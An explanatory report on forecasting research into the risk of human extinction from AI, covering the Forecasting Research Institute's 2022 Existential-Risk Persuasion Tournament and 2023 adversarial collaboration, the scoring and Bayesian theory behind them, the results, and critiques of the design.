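# Why superforecasters and AI experts did not converge on the risk of human extinction from AI

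## What the forecasters were asked, and why agreement was expected

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament was a forecasting contest about threats to humanity's survival, including artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict the future, ran it from June to October 2022 and rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part. Some were superforecasters, who had earned that title by predicting world events accurately in earlier contests. The others were experts whom FRI had chosen for their knowledge of AI, biological, nuclear or climate risk, or of existential risk in general.

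Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described the main questions in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants estimated the chance that each threat would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and the chance that it would cause human extinction. They did this for several dates, the last being 2100. By the end, the domain experts put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 1%, and the two groups disagreed sharply about AI. In 2023 FRI tried again with 22 people, half very worried about AI and half hardly worried, and the two sides barely moved toward each other. Probability theory gives a reason to expect more agreement, since people who reason well and share what they know should end up with similar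 estimates.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

The term "superforecaster" comes from a forecasting competition among five university teams, which the research arm of the US intelligence community, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), funded from 2011 to 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. According to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), thousands of volunteers gave the project over a million forecasts on more than 500 events, and it won by a wide margin every year. At the end of each year the researchers picked the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in teams with one another. Their scores stayed high across hundreds of questions, whereas scores due to luck should have fallen back toward the average the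 next year.

Most of the questions had answers within months. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied the first two years, when forecasters received 199 questions that stayed open for an average of 109 days and a maximum of 418. One asked whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012, and another whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt before the end of November 2011. Tetlock's *How much better can we get* reports that superforecaster teams predicted events 400 days away as well as regular forecasters predicted events 150 days away. That is a big advantage, but 400 days is far shorter than the 78 years between the tournament and 2100. It is still unknown whether skill over months carries over to years. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) hopes to find out as forecasts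 for 2030 come due, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Among the habits the Good Judgment researchers measured, the best predictor of accuracy was how often a person revised a forecast. The superforecasters of 2022 had earned their reputations partly by changing their minds, so mere stubbornness is an unlikely explanation for how little they revised their forecasts on AI.

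Domain experts usually have no such record of scored forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, distinguish two things that an expert may know and a generalist may not: durable principles of cause and effect, such as how centrifuges relate to highly enriched uranium, and facts about the case at hand, such as what satellite photographs of a North Korean reactor show. They also warn that specialists have career reasons to think their own subject important and may raise too many false alarms.

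Their study is one of the few direct tests of whether expertise helps with long-range forecasts. Tetlock had collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997, some reaching 25 years ahead, and the last of these came due in 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The samples were small, the forecasters had little time to think, and the generalists were not superforecasters, a category that did not yet exist. Better evidence is slow to arrive because, as the Open Philanthropy page *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out, every proper experiment on long-range forecasting takes ten years or more to yield a result.

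Three months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that they expected superforecasters to predict more accurately and specialists to be better at naming the early warning signs of a disaster.

### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast states how likely a person thinks an event is, from 0% to 100%. A single forecast of 30% is neither right nor wrong whatever happens, so researchers score people over many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). For a yes-or-no question, the outcome that occurred counts as 1 and the other as 0, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the probabilities the forecaster gave. A forecaster who put 75% on what then happened scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. If the other outcome had occurred, the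 score would have been 1.125. Mellers and colleagues found that the average participant in the IARPA contest scored 0.30, while someone who spread the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53.

The errors are squared so that forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe. If a person believes the chance of an event is p and reports q, their expected score is 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper.

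Brier scores work less well for very rare events. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, they score 1.96 and 1.996, which are nearly the same despite the tenfold difference in their forecasts. For existential risk, Karger and colleagues preferred a logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. On that scale the same two people get −4.6 and −6.9, and anyone who said 0% gets minus infinity, which no other forecast can offset.

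Neither rule can score a forecast about 2100 today, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score it. Waiting until 2100 would also do little to show which forecaster was better. If humanity is still here then, a person who said 1% will get a Brier score of 0.0002 and a person who said 6% will get 0.0072, and both will look like excellent forecasters. People also tend to underestimate how fast steady annual risks accumulate, as Tetlock and colleagues note. A 1% risk of nuclear war each year, for example, adds up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%, over a century.

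### How evidence should move an estimate

Odds are another way to write a probability: the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. In this form Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

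The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Two mechanics, Ruth and Tom, wonder whether a seal inside a car's engine has failed. Ruth says the probability is 50% and Tom says 10%. They run a test that is positive for 90% of failed seals and 10% of sound ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9. The test comes out positive, so Ruth's odds go from 1 to 1 up to 9 to 1, or 90%, and Tom's go from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 1, or 50%. Both have changed their estimates a lot, but Ruth's odds are still nine times Tom's. One person's odds divided by another's is called the odds ratio, and it doesn't change when both people see the same evidence and interpret it the same way.

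Two people who disagree can move closer when one shares information the other lacks. Suppose Ruth and Tom both began with a 50% estimate that a seal had failed, and Tom lowered his to 10% after he checked the coolant and found the tank full, which is nine times as likely with a sound seal as with a failed one. Once he tells Ruth, she has to divide her odds by nine as well, which brings her to 10%. Argument about AI could work the same way, with experts sharing technical facts and superforecasters sharing what happened in comparable cases.

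### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a stronger result, in which Tom need not mention the coolant at all. Suppose two people have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Each then learns different things and estimates the probability of some event. If the two estimates are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, because it requires that both people know the estimates, that each knows the other knows them, that each knows the other knows this, and so on without end.

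In the proof, each person's information divides the possible states of the world into cells, and the person cannot tell apart the states within a cell. If the estimates are common knowledge, some set of states that includes the true one is made up of whole cells for both Ruth and Tom, and throughout that set Ruth's estimate is a and Tom's is b. The probability of the event over the whole set is a weighted average of Ruth's estimates in her cells, which are all a, so it is also a. The same reasoning with Tom's cells gives b. Since Ruth and Tom share a prior, both calculations give the probability of the same event over the same set, so a equals b.

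The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain, in a passage that Econlib reproduces, that another person's opinion summarizes everything that person knows. If Ruth trusts Tom's reasoning and knows that he started with the same beliefs as she did, his 10% estimate is evidence about the engine, and she should adjust her own estimate when she hears it. Tom should then consider how much she changed it.

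The theorem's conditions are strict, and not all of them are stated. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four that the proof relies on without stating, including that it is common knowledge that each person uses Bayes's rule. Real forecasters meet such conditions loosely at best. Still, the theorem limits the possible explanations for a lasting disagreement. If two people have heard each other's numbers and reasons and remain far apart, either they started from different priors or at least one of them doubts how the other reasons.

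### A plan for questions without answers

The 2022 plan by Karger and colleagues aimed to get useful forecasts, and some agreement, on questions that nobody can score in time. Its main method was reciprocal scoring, in which researchers randomly split highly accurate forecasters into two teams and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Researchers can then score a forecast about 2100 within days. The plan calls this skill intersubjective accuracy, and in earlier experiments on questions with short deadlines it had correlated closely with ordinary accuracy.

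One worry is that teams would settle on a number that took little effort. The plan's appendix considers three forecasters who win a prize only if they all name the same death toll from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case anyone who deviates alone loses the prize. The low-effort answers are ruled out if everyone believes that at least one person will do the work, and that people who do the work will reach the same answer. Karger and colleagues call this second belief the "common prior" assumption, and it serves much the same purpose as Aumann's. Two groups that both study AI carefully and reach very different numbers are a counterexample to it.

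The plan also asked for short-run questions that bear on the long-run danger. Forecasters would arrange them in a conditional tree, which gives the probability of the final disaster separately for each answer to an earlier question. To compare candidate questions the authors defined an evidence ratio:

evidence ratio = |average forecast if A happens − average forecast if A does not| ÷ (ε + average spread among forecasters within each branch)

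Here ε is a small constant. Suppose that forecasters put the risk at 20% on average if A happens and at 5% if it does not, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in each case. The ratio is then about 3. One of the paper's example trees starts with whether AI will score above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. Another starts with whether the Boston Red Sox will win baseball's World Series, and its ratio is close to zero. A good question also has a real chance of a surprising answer. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly change forecasters' estimates of the risk of nuclear extinction, but it is so improbable that asking about it teaches them little. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea is much more likely, but it would barely change their estimates.

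Persuasion was a separate contest. Each team would offer explanations and earn credit when they made other people's forecasts more accurate. If a reader moves from 40% to 60% on an event that then happens, the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.16, and the team earns the difference. If the event does not happen, the team loses the same amount. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked this way, so a team could persuade others while making their forecasts less accurate.

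Karger and colleagues expected such exercises to bring people together. They imagined two factions with the same values, one of which puts the chance of a dangerous outcome at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 999 in 1,000. They wrote that in theory the two "should converge" once each had to predict the other's predictions about an impartial panel. They added that agreement between teams doesn't guarantee that they are right, because they might share a misconception.

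For large gaps that remain, they recommended an adversarial collaboration, in which people with clashing views jointly design a test of their competing predictions. In the version that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, the participants also agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. The method's record is modestly encouraging. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects and found that they rarely gave up their original theory, though many came away with a more nuanced view of the problem. These results may overstate the method's success, since all 29 came from projects that had been published or were close to it. A collaboration that Tetlock began in 2013 with Nassim Taleb, a writer on rare and extreme events, never got that far. It fell apart partly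 because Tetlock did not accept that making institutions robust to shocks could replace estimating how likely the shocks are.

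## The 2022 tournament and the gap it left

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used much of the plan by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock in the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, according to FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later.

The idea for the tournament came partly from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book in which the philosopher Toby Ord gave his own estimates of the main risks to humanity. Many people cited Ord's numbers, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, but nobody had systematically asked a large group of experts for theirs. Karger and Tetlock applied for funding in the summer of 2021.

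### Who took part

More than 500 people expressed interest in joining as experts. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, a third person settled their disagreements, and FRI offered places to those it judged best qualified. These details come from the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, which *Deep Analysis* quotes at length. *Deep Analysis* compares FRI's 2023 report with the later article. The AI model Claude wrote it for The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of research.

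The tournament began with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of FRI's summaries reverse these numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the main AI questions, so there must have been more than 80 of them. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI, and Karger recalled about ten who specialized in nuclear risk.

Neither group was a random sample. A reader's comment beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes a finding from the institute's full report that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Many members of this movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, rank AI among the gravest threats to humanity. The experts may therefore have been more worried than AI specialists at large, although Karger pointed out that their estimates resembled those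 in earlier expert surveys. Some of the most worried specialists may also have stayed away because they were too busy working on the dangers. The superforecasters who took part were probably also more worried than superforecasters in general. Three others told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about the risks.

### Four stages of forecasting

Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. FRI then put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from all the fields, and asked them to discuss the questions and revise their forecasts. In the third stage it merged these teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued directly with each other. In the last stage each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants gave reasons for their forecasts at every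 stage, and by the end they had written more than five million words on an online platform.

Everyone answered the questions about existential risk by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection from 45 questions with nearer deadlines, such as the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024, and could choose to answer more of them.

The organizers asked participants for at least three hours of work a week and offered them $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The 2022 plan had proposed rewarding persuasion by measuring how much an explanation improved other people's accuracy. In the tournament itself, teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and FRI paid the winners cash prizes.

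For questions about dates after 2030, FRI rewarded accuracy by reciprocal scoring. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, explains that participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The closer these predictions were to each group's median, the higher the score. If the experts' median for some disaster was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.4%, someone who predicted 4% and 0.5% would score better than someone who predicted 10% and 5%, regardless of their own forecasts. This let people be honest about an unusual opinion without losing money, as long as they knew it was unusual.

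### What counted as catastrophe and extinction

FRI spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier authors had used "AI risk" for anything from a nuisance to human extinction. The threshold for a catastrophe was the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people in 2022. Extinction included any fall in the world population below 5,000, and forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause it by each date.

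Under that threshold, a disaster that killed 99.9% of eight billion people would have counted as a catastrophe but not as extinction, because eight million people would still be alive. Ord's *Precipice* used a broader category, existential catastrophe, which means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and can include disasters with many survivors. The book's 10% estimate for AI also covers the period to 2120, so it can't be compared directly with the tournament's figures.

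FRI's funders worried that open discussion of biological risk might spread dangerous information, so participants did not debate pandemics that kill a tenth of humanity or more. Most of them gave estimates once, in a survey after the tournament, with separate questions for engineered and natural pathogens.

### The final forecasts

FRI summarized each group by its median, the middle forecast when all are put in order, so that a few extreme answers would have little effect. In the table, "experts" means all the experts in the rows for any cause, but only the specialists on that threat in the rows for AI and nuclear war. Non-human causes include asteroid strikes and other natural disasters. The last column shows the experts' odds divided by the superforecasters' odds.

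| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.5 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.3 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6.3 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8.1 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.5 |
| Extinction from non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 0.9 |

The experts' 3% probability of extinction from AI is odds of 0.03/0.97, or 0.0309. That is about eight times the superforecasters' odds, which were 0.0038/0.9962, or 0.0038, from a probability of 0.38%. By Bayes's rule, closing this gap would require one side to know something that the other had overlooked, and that is eight times as likely to be true if AI will cause extinction as if it won't, or the reverse. Ruth and Tom, the two mechanics, were nine to one apart, and a single fact about the coolant brought them together. The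 tournament's participants had four months to find a comparable fact about AI.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other threat when measured in percentage points, by about ten points for catastrophe and 2.6 for extinction. They differed by half a point on nuclear extinction because both estimates were small. In odds, though, the nuclear specialists were nearly as far from the superforecasters as the AI specialists were. The gap over AI is therefore more unusual for its consequences than for its ratio. A government that wanted to keep every risk of catastrophe below 5% would act on AI if it believed the experts and might do nothing if it believed the superforecasters.

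Karger pointed to the risk from non-human causes, for which the two groups gave almost the same estimate. Astronomers and geologists have a long record of how often large asteroids hit the Earth. If the experts were simply gloomy, or careless with small numbers, they should have overestimated this risk too. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics. A person's general sense of how fragile the world is seems to affect their estimates more when there is no record to constrain them.

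The superforecasters did not think AI a trivial danger in comparison with others. These are their medians for 2100:

| Threat | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Pathogens, natural and engineered | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill nearly everyone. Dividing their probability of extinction by their probability of catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely they thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. The result is about 2% for nuclear war and 18% for AI. The AI experts put the risk from AI at 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe, which gives 25%. Ratios of medians are only a guide to what individuals believed, but these suggest that the groups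 differed mostly over whether AI would ever cause a catastrophe on that scale, and much less over whether such a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

### How far opinions moved

In the first stage, before participants saw one another's forecasts, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end of the tournament, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' odds were still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from nearly 13 times.

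Both medians fell. The superforecasters ended further from the experts' original view than they had started, so all of the narrowing came from the experts. Karger did not put much weight on the experts' shift. It was statistically significant by a conventional test, but that test assumes the forecasts are independent, and the participants had spent months reading each other's arguments. The experts may also have been reacting to the news, since AI safety was getting more attention at the time.

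Estimates of total extinction risk, and of AI extinction by 2050, also came somewhat closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in the peer-reviewed article *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views. FRI's announcement adds that this was true even of the most active participants. The article's explanation is that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since nobody would soon prove them wrong about 2100.

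Karger followed the debates as they happened and saw two kinds of exchange. Sometimes one person pointed out a fact that another had missed, and the other agreed and changed their forecast. In other cases, an expert cited Ord's estimates, a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and they repeated the argument without progress. Under Bayes's rule, one would expect the second kind when people have no new facts to offer. Ord's estimates could move a superforecaster only if the superforecaster already trusted his judgment.

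FRI couldn't measure how forecasts changed on the 45 shorter-run questions because too few people had given both an early and a later forecast on the same question. Karger called this a flaw in the project.

### The best predictors of other people's views

Superforecasters scored higher than experts on intersubjective accuracy, the skill of predicting what others will say. In both groups, people with higher scores tended to give lower estimates of every risk. Hadshar compares the top fifth of scorers in each group with everyone else. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. The five AI experts in the top fifth gave a median of 0.24%, against 3% for all AI experts. The odds implied by these experts' median were less than three times those implied by the top superforecasters' median.

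This was the closest the two groups came to agreeing on the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, and their estimates were low. Earlier experiments on short-run questions suggested that the people who understand other forecasters best are also the best forecasters. If that holds here, the lower estimates deserve more weight.

There are good reasons for caution, partly because the five experts are too few to represent a profession. The superforecasters' advantage also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, as the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community and have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may have scored well because they already knew one another's opinions. No one knows whether people who are good at predicting others' opinions also make more accurate forecasts over decades.

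Worried participants may have scored low because of a more ordinary mistake. People often assume that others think much as they do, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that people with strong fears about AI overestimated how high other people's long-range estimates of AI risk would be. In this tournament, that assumption would have lowered the most worried participants' scores. It doesn't fully explain the pattern, though, because the top scorers on AI extinction had medians below those of both groups. If forecasters had only been projecting their own views, the highest scorers should have been people whose estimates lay between the two group medians.

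### What the groups agreed on

The two sides had similar expectations for the near future of AI. Karger's team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found few short-run questions on which their median forecasts differed much.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters. They thought the largest AI training run by 2024 would cost about $65 million, while the superforecasters thought $35 million. Karger said in 2024 that both figures would prove too low. FRI also asked by what year an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers, and the experts' median was 2038 and the superforecasters' 2050. For an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of abilities, the medians were 2046 and 2060. So the typical superforecaster expected such a system within about 40 years, and still put the chance that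 AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at well under 1%.

The groups' forecasts diverged when the questions turned from AI's capabilities to its effects on the world. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, more than twice as fast as it has ever grown. The superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The experts' odds were 11 to 16 times the superforecasters', a wider gap than the one over extinction. Karger suggested that someone could expect AI to improve quickly and still think that businesses and governments would adopt it slowly and under regulation. Such a person would expect less growth and probably less danger.

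A survey after the tournament tested how much of the disagreement depended on timing by having participants assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or that transforms society as profoundly. The 78 superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts, just over 20 of them, raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' odds of extinction fell from about 9 times the superforecasters' to about 6 times, so most of the gap remained even when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive at least 30 years before 2100. The survey did not repeat the tournament's detailed definition of extinction, so the two sets of answers may not be exactly comparable.

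Although the two groups' estimates of the danger from AI differed eightfold, they largely agreed on where additional resources should go. FRI asked both groups, before and after the tournament, how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the different risks. Both gave AI the largest share every time. FRI also asked them to divide $50 billion as if nobody had yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. AI again came first, except that after the tournament the superforecasters gave more to nuclear risk. Hadshar interprets this to mean that the superforecasters saw AI as underfunded for its size, even if nuclear war deserved more money in total.

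### Weaknesses of the design

The Unjournal published two reviews of FRI's report in the summer of 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). According to *Deep Analysis*, the reviewers' criticisms included the choice of experts, the number of dropouts, the statistics, and how the platform showed participants earlier forecasts.

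Seeing an earlier number can pull a person's next estimate toward it, which psychologists call anchoring. Someone who has defended 0.1% in front of a team may also be embarrassed to move to 5%. The Delphi method, an older technique for pooling expert opinion, addresses this by keeping participants anonymous while they revise their estimates over several rounds. FRI also used several rounds but did not guarantee anonymity after the first stage. In the 2025 article, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this choice "may have been a mistake" and recommend anonymous judgments throughout any future tournament. Anonymity might have produced more movement, but it could not have removed the original gap, because the participants made their first forecasts privately.

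The effect of dropouts is harder to assess. Only 111 of the 169 participants completed all four stages (72 of the 89 superforecasters and 39 of the 80 experts), so 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts left early. FRI's final AI medians nonetheless cover 88 superforecasters, at least 16 of whom did not finish. Those people missed part of the discussion that was supposed to change their minds, so the medians may understate how much it affected those who stayed. On the other hand, the experts who stayed for four months may have been unusually committed to the subject. The 2025 article contains no formal analysis of whether the people who left differed from those who remained.

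The reviewers also thought that FRI's confidence intervals represented the uncertainty poorly. FRI calculated them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the actual forecasts and measuring how much the median varies between samples. A narrow interval shows that a similar group of people would probably give a similar median. It doesn't show how unsure each person was or whether the whole group was wrong. Resampling individuals also treats them as independent, although teammates who have read one another's arguments can easily share a mistake.

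Some participants also found the discussions slow and superficial. Karger said that FRI had not required people to talk by video for a set number of hours, and that no moderator had helped those who still strongly disagreed work out why.

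## The 2023 adversarial collaboration

FRI ran a second study in April and May 2023, partly to find out whether the two sides had stayed apart because the 2022 discussions were too slow and superficial for either to properly understand the other's case. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, which FRI published in March 2024, quotes three people who had made this complaint about the tournament.

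Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He said even the AI experts might have been "people who make robot arms or something". He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little for even a smart person to absorb the subject.

Peter McCluskey, who took part, blamed the choice of experts. He had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought that a respectable publication on some kind of catastrophic risk had been enough to qualify. In his view, this made them better guides than politicians or pundits, though perhaps not by much. He also admitted that he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed with people who thought recent AI progress was hype. He had spent so long on LessWrong, an online forum where worry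 about AI is common, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people still held this view.

Damien Laird, another participant, saw the comments and chat messages dwindle as the tournament went on. He had more doubts about the format than about the people. In an online comment, he recalled many conversations in which both sides had learned something and changed their minds, but he was not sure that any had taken place in a comment thread, where people reply in their own time. Throughout the tournament he wanted to discuss the disagreements on calls, though he conceded that calls would be hard to organize and would make the exchanges harder to study.

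Other readers made the opposite complaint, that the experts spent too much time with people who shared their outlook and too little with thoughtful skeptics. Both complaints imply that if each side has evidence the other hasn't absorbed, spending enough time on each other's arguments should bring their estimates together.

### Choosing the two groups

FRI drew its 11 skeptics from the tournament. They had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and the researchers or other participants had found them collaborative and thought they gave good reasons for their forecasts. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

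The concerned group was made up of 11 people FRI expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended the first candidates. FRI then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, including some at the research organizations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several members of the group had strong public records on short-run forecasts, so both sides included skilled forecasters.

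The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. This is broader than the 2022 tournament's definition of extinction, which required fewer than 5,000 survivors. For example, a population that fell to 500,000 and never recovered would count only under the 2023 definition.

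Recruiting participants this way made the starting gap much wider than the one between superforecasters and experts in general. The median AI expert in the tournament gave extinction a 3% chance, whereas the median member of the concerned group began at 25% for the broader outcome. The skeptics began at 0.10%, compared with 0.38% for all the tournament's superforecasters. The size of the gap in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of how superforecasters and AI experts differ in general, and the change in the gap is more informative.

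### Eight weeks of argument

FRI asked participants to work 3 to 10 hours a week for eight weeks and paid them by the hour for up to 10 hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most FRI would pay for, and the median concerned participant worked 31. Some participants worked extra hours unpaid.

Before the debate began, the skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, which make a case for taking advanced AI very seriously, and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions where they could question AI risk specialists from the AI company DeepMind, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Open Philanthropy.

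Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. Moderators from FRI ran about 35 of these one-hour calls and asked follow-up questions, while a few pairs talked without a moderator. Between calls the participants argued on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when an exchange turned combative.

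Much of this answered the critics' complaints. The project included the calls Laird had wanted and dropped the dozen other questions Alexander had objected to. Participants still had to forecast 33 possible cruxes at about ten minutes each and four more at about an hour each, but at that pace the forecasts would have taken roughly ten hours. That left most of a typical skeptic's 80 hours for reading, writing and arguing about AI.

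### How little the forecasts changed

These are the two groups' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

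At the start, the concerned group's median odds were 1 to 3 and the skeptics' were 1 to 999, an odds ratio of 333. By the end, the ratio had fallen to about 208, a reduction by a factor of 1.6. Four months of discussion in 2022 had reduced the ratio for extinction by almost exactly the same factor, from nearly 13 to about 8. The 2023 collaboration had better moderation, more hours and a single subject, but it did not narrow the gap by a visibly larger factor.

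Even this small narrowing is fragile, because the median of a group of 11 is one person's forecast and a single change of mind can shift it. The skeptics' mean fell while their median rose, so whether they became more worried depends on the average used. With means instead of medians, the odds ratio falls from about 73 to about 68.

The ranges in the table show how loosely the two labels fit. At the end, the most worried skeptic and the least worried member of the concerned group nearly agreed, at 2% and 2.4%. Among the skeptics, the highest final estimate was about 20,000 times the lowest, a far larger ratio than the one between the two groups' medians. But someone at 0.0001% and someone at 0.1% would probably behave in much the same way.

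### Who moved, and why

Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and a sixth raised an estimate only to correct a typing error. Excluding that correction, 15 of the 22 participants changed their forecasts, and 11 of those moved toward the other group's view.

Shortly before the collaboration, OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger language model than the one behind the original ChatGPT, and governments and the public were beginning to react. Three of the six participants who became less worried cited that reaction. One lowered their estimate of the risk from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention made a coordinated slowdown of AI research seem more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because the relevant people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third,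 who had barely considered regulation at first, went from 21% to 18% after judging it fairly likely that at least the European Union and the United States would pass rules that reduced the danger.

Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not count as an existential catastrophe under FRI's definition. The third gave no reason.

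Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments. That is fair for the first two, who cited news they would have read anyway. The third, who began to think about regulation during the debate, may have been influenced by the skeptics' argument that societies respond to danger, even without saying so. The participant who revised a base rate was using the kind of evidence the skeptics preferred. At a generous count, the debate may have persuaded two or three of the concerned participants to lower their estimates slightly.

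The policy news also helps explain why one side changed its estimate and the other didn't. Evidence changes an estimate only to the extent that it is surprising. The news in the spring of 2023 surprised people who had feared that governments would ignore AI, but those who had always expected governments to step in had already allowed for it in their estimates.

### When most people die but humanity survives

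To test whether the two sides disagreed only about whether a few people would survive an AI catastrophe, FRI asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%, so they also disagreed about the danger itself.

The skeptics thought mass death was about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe, so part of the original gap came from the definition. But the concerned group's estimate for mass death was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%, which is still a 47-fold difference in odds. Dividing each group's final estimate for existential catastrophe by its estimate for mass death gives about 12% for the skeptics and 63% for the concerned group. The concerned group therefore gave mass death a probability 32 times higher, and also put the chance that humanity would never recover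 from it about five times higher. These are ratios of medians, so they are only a rough guide. The same calculation for the tournament gave 18% and 25%, though for different people and a much lower threshold of deaths.
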